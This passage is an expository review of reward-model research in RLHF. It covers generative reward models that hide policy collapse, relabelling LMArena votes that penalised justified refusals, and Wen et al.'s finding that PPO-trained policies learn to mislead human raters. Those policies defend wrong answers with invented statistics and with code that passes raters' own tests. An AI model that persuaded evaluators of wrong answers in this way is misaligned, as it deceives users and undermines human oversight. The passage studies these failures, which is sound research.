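*R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. These are language models that write out a judgement before choosing an answer, and they had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, including PPE's human votes. The reward rose steadily when each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy. On tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. A developer who looked only at the reward and the benchmark accuracy would have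 had no warning of this, though a single comparison can't show how often it happens.

### Relabelling votes against refusals

Predicting the labels more accurately can even be harmful, as when LMArena users vote against justified refusals. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B on the site's votes and tested it on RewardBench 2. It chose the right answer for only 8.9% of the safety prompts. Choosing at random would have been right about 25% of the time, so the model had evidently learned to score harmful answers higher.

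Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature their method had found. Accuracy on the safety prompts rose by 37 percentage points (reported as "37%") to 46.2%. Performance on the rest of the benchmark stayed within the original model's margin of error.

The safety labels don't depend on LMArena's visitors, because Malik and colleagues produced them with written rubrics, GPT-4o and a manual check of every example. But each safety prompt comes with one answer that doesn't comply and three that do, so a reward model that favoured all refusals, sensible or not, would also score well. Testing the model on harmless requests where one of the answers is a needless refusal would show whether the relabelling had gone too far.

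Movva and colleagues scored reward models but didn't train a policy with the relabelled data. Benchmark accuracy is only weakly linked to trained behaviour, so a chatbot might become safer by much less than the 37-point gain suggests. Still, the result shows that accuracy on held-out votes can be misleading. The reversed labels contradict what visitors chose, so the safer reward model would probably predict new LMArena votes slightly less well.

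The same votes also rank chatbots. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with reversed labels, the ratings of 16 of 30 chatbots changed by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by 112.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

Many LMArena voters presumably knew they were choosing an answer to a toxic request. Raters may also reward a wrong answer because they believe it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes this mistake more common.

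Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a policy built from LLaMA-2-7B read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The correct answers came from three to five readers without a time limit. In the second, a policy built from Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed every official test, 34 on average. After training both policies with PPO, they asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training. The judges had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program.

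| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Rater errors, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of human verdicts on such arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, model of Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

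Approval rose in all three cases, but the policies hardly became more correct. The third column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. In the first row, raters misjudged 58.5% of the trained policy's answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The trained policies had become better at defending wrong answers. One cited invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing that persuaded the rater. Their programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. Raters spent about as much time on the trained policies' answers as on the original policies' answers, so they hadn't become lazier.

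The programming reward was a simple rule, because Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. They chose the rule after watching how raters check programs, and it predicted the raters' verdicts well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two raters and 0.49 between the raters and the full set of official tests. Choosing a reward by how well it predicts the labels would therefore favour the rule over correctness. But when Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness instead, the policies became more correct, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often.

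Wen and colleagues used two difficult tasks, 7-billion-parameter models and raters under time pressure, so the size of the effect may be very different elsewhere. The later experiments by Malik, Razin, Shang and their colleagues rely on benchmarks, other reward models or language-model judges, so they can't show whether people would be misled. Collecting new preferences on the trained policy's answers might make the problem worse, because raters would approve many of the persuasive errors and the next reward model could learn to reward them too.
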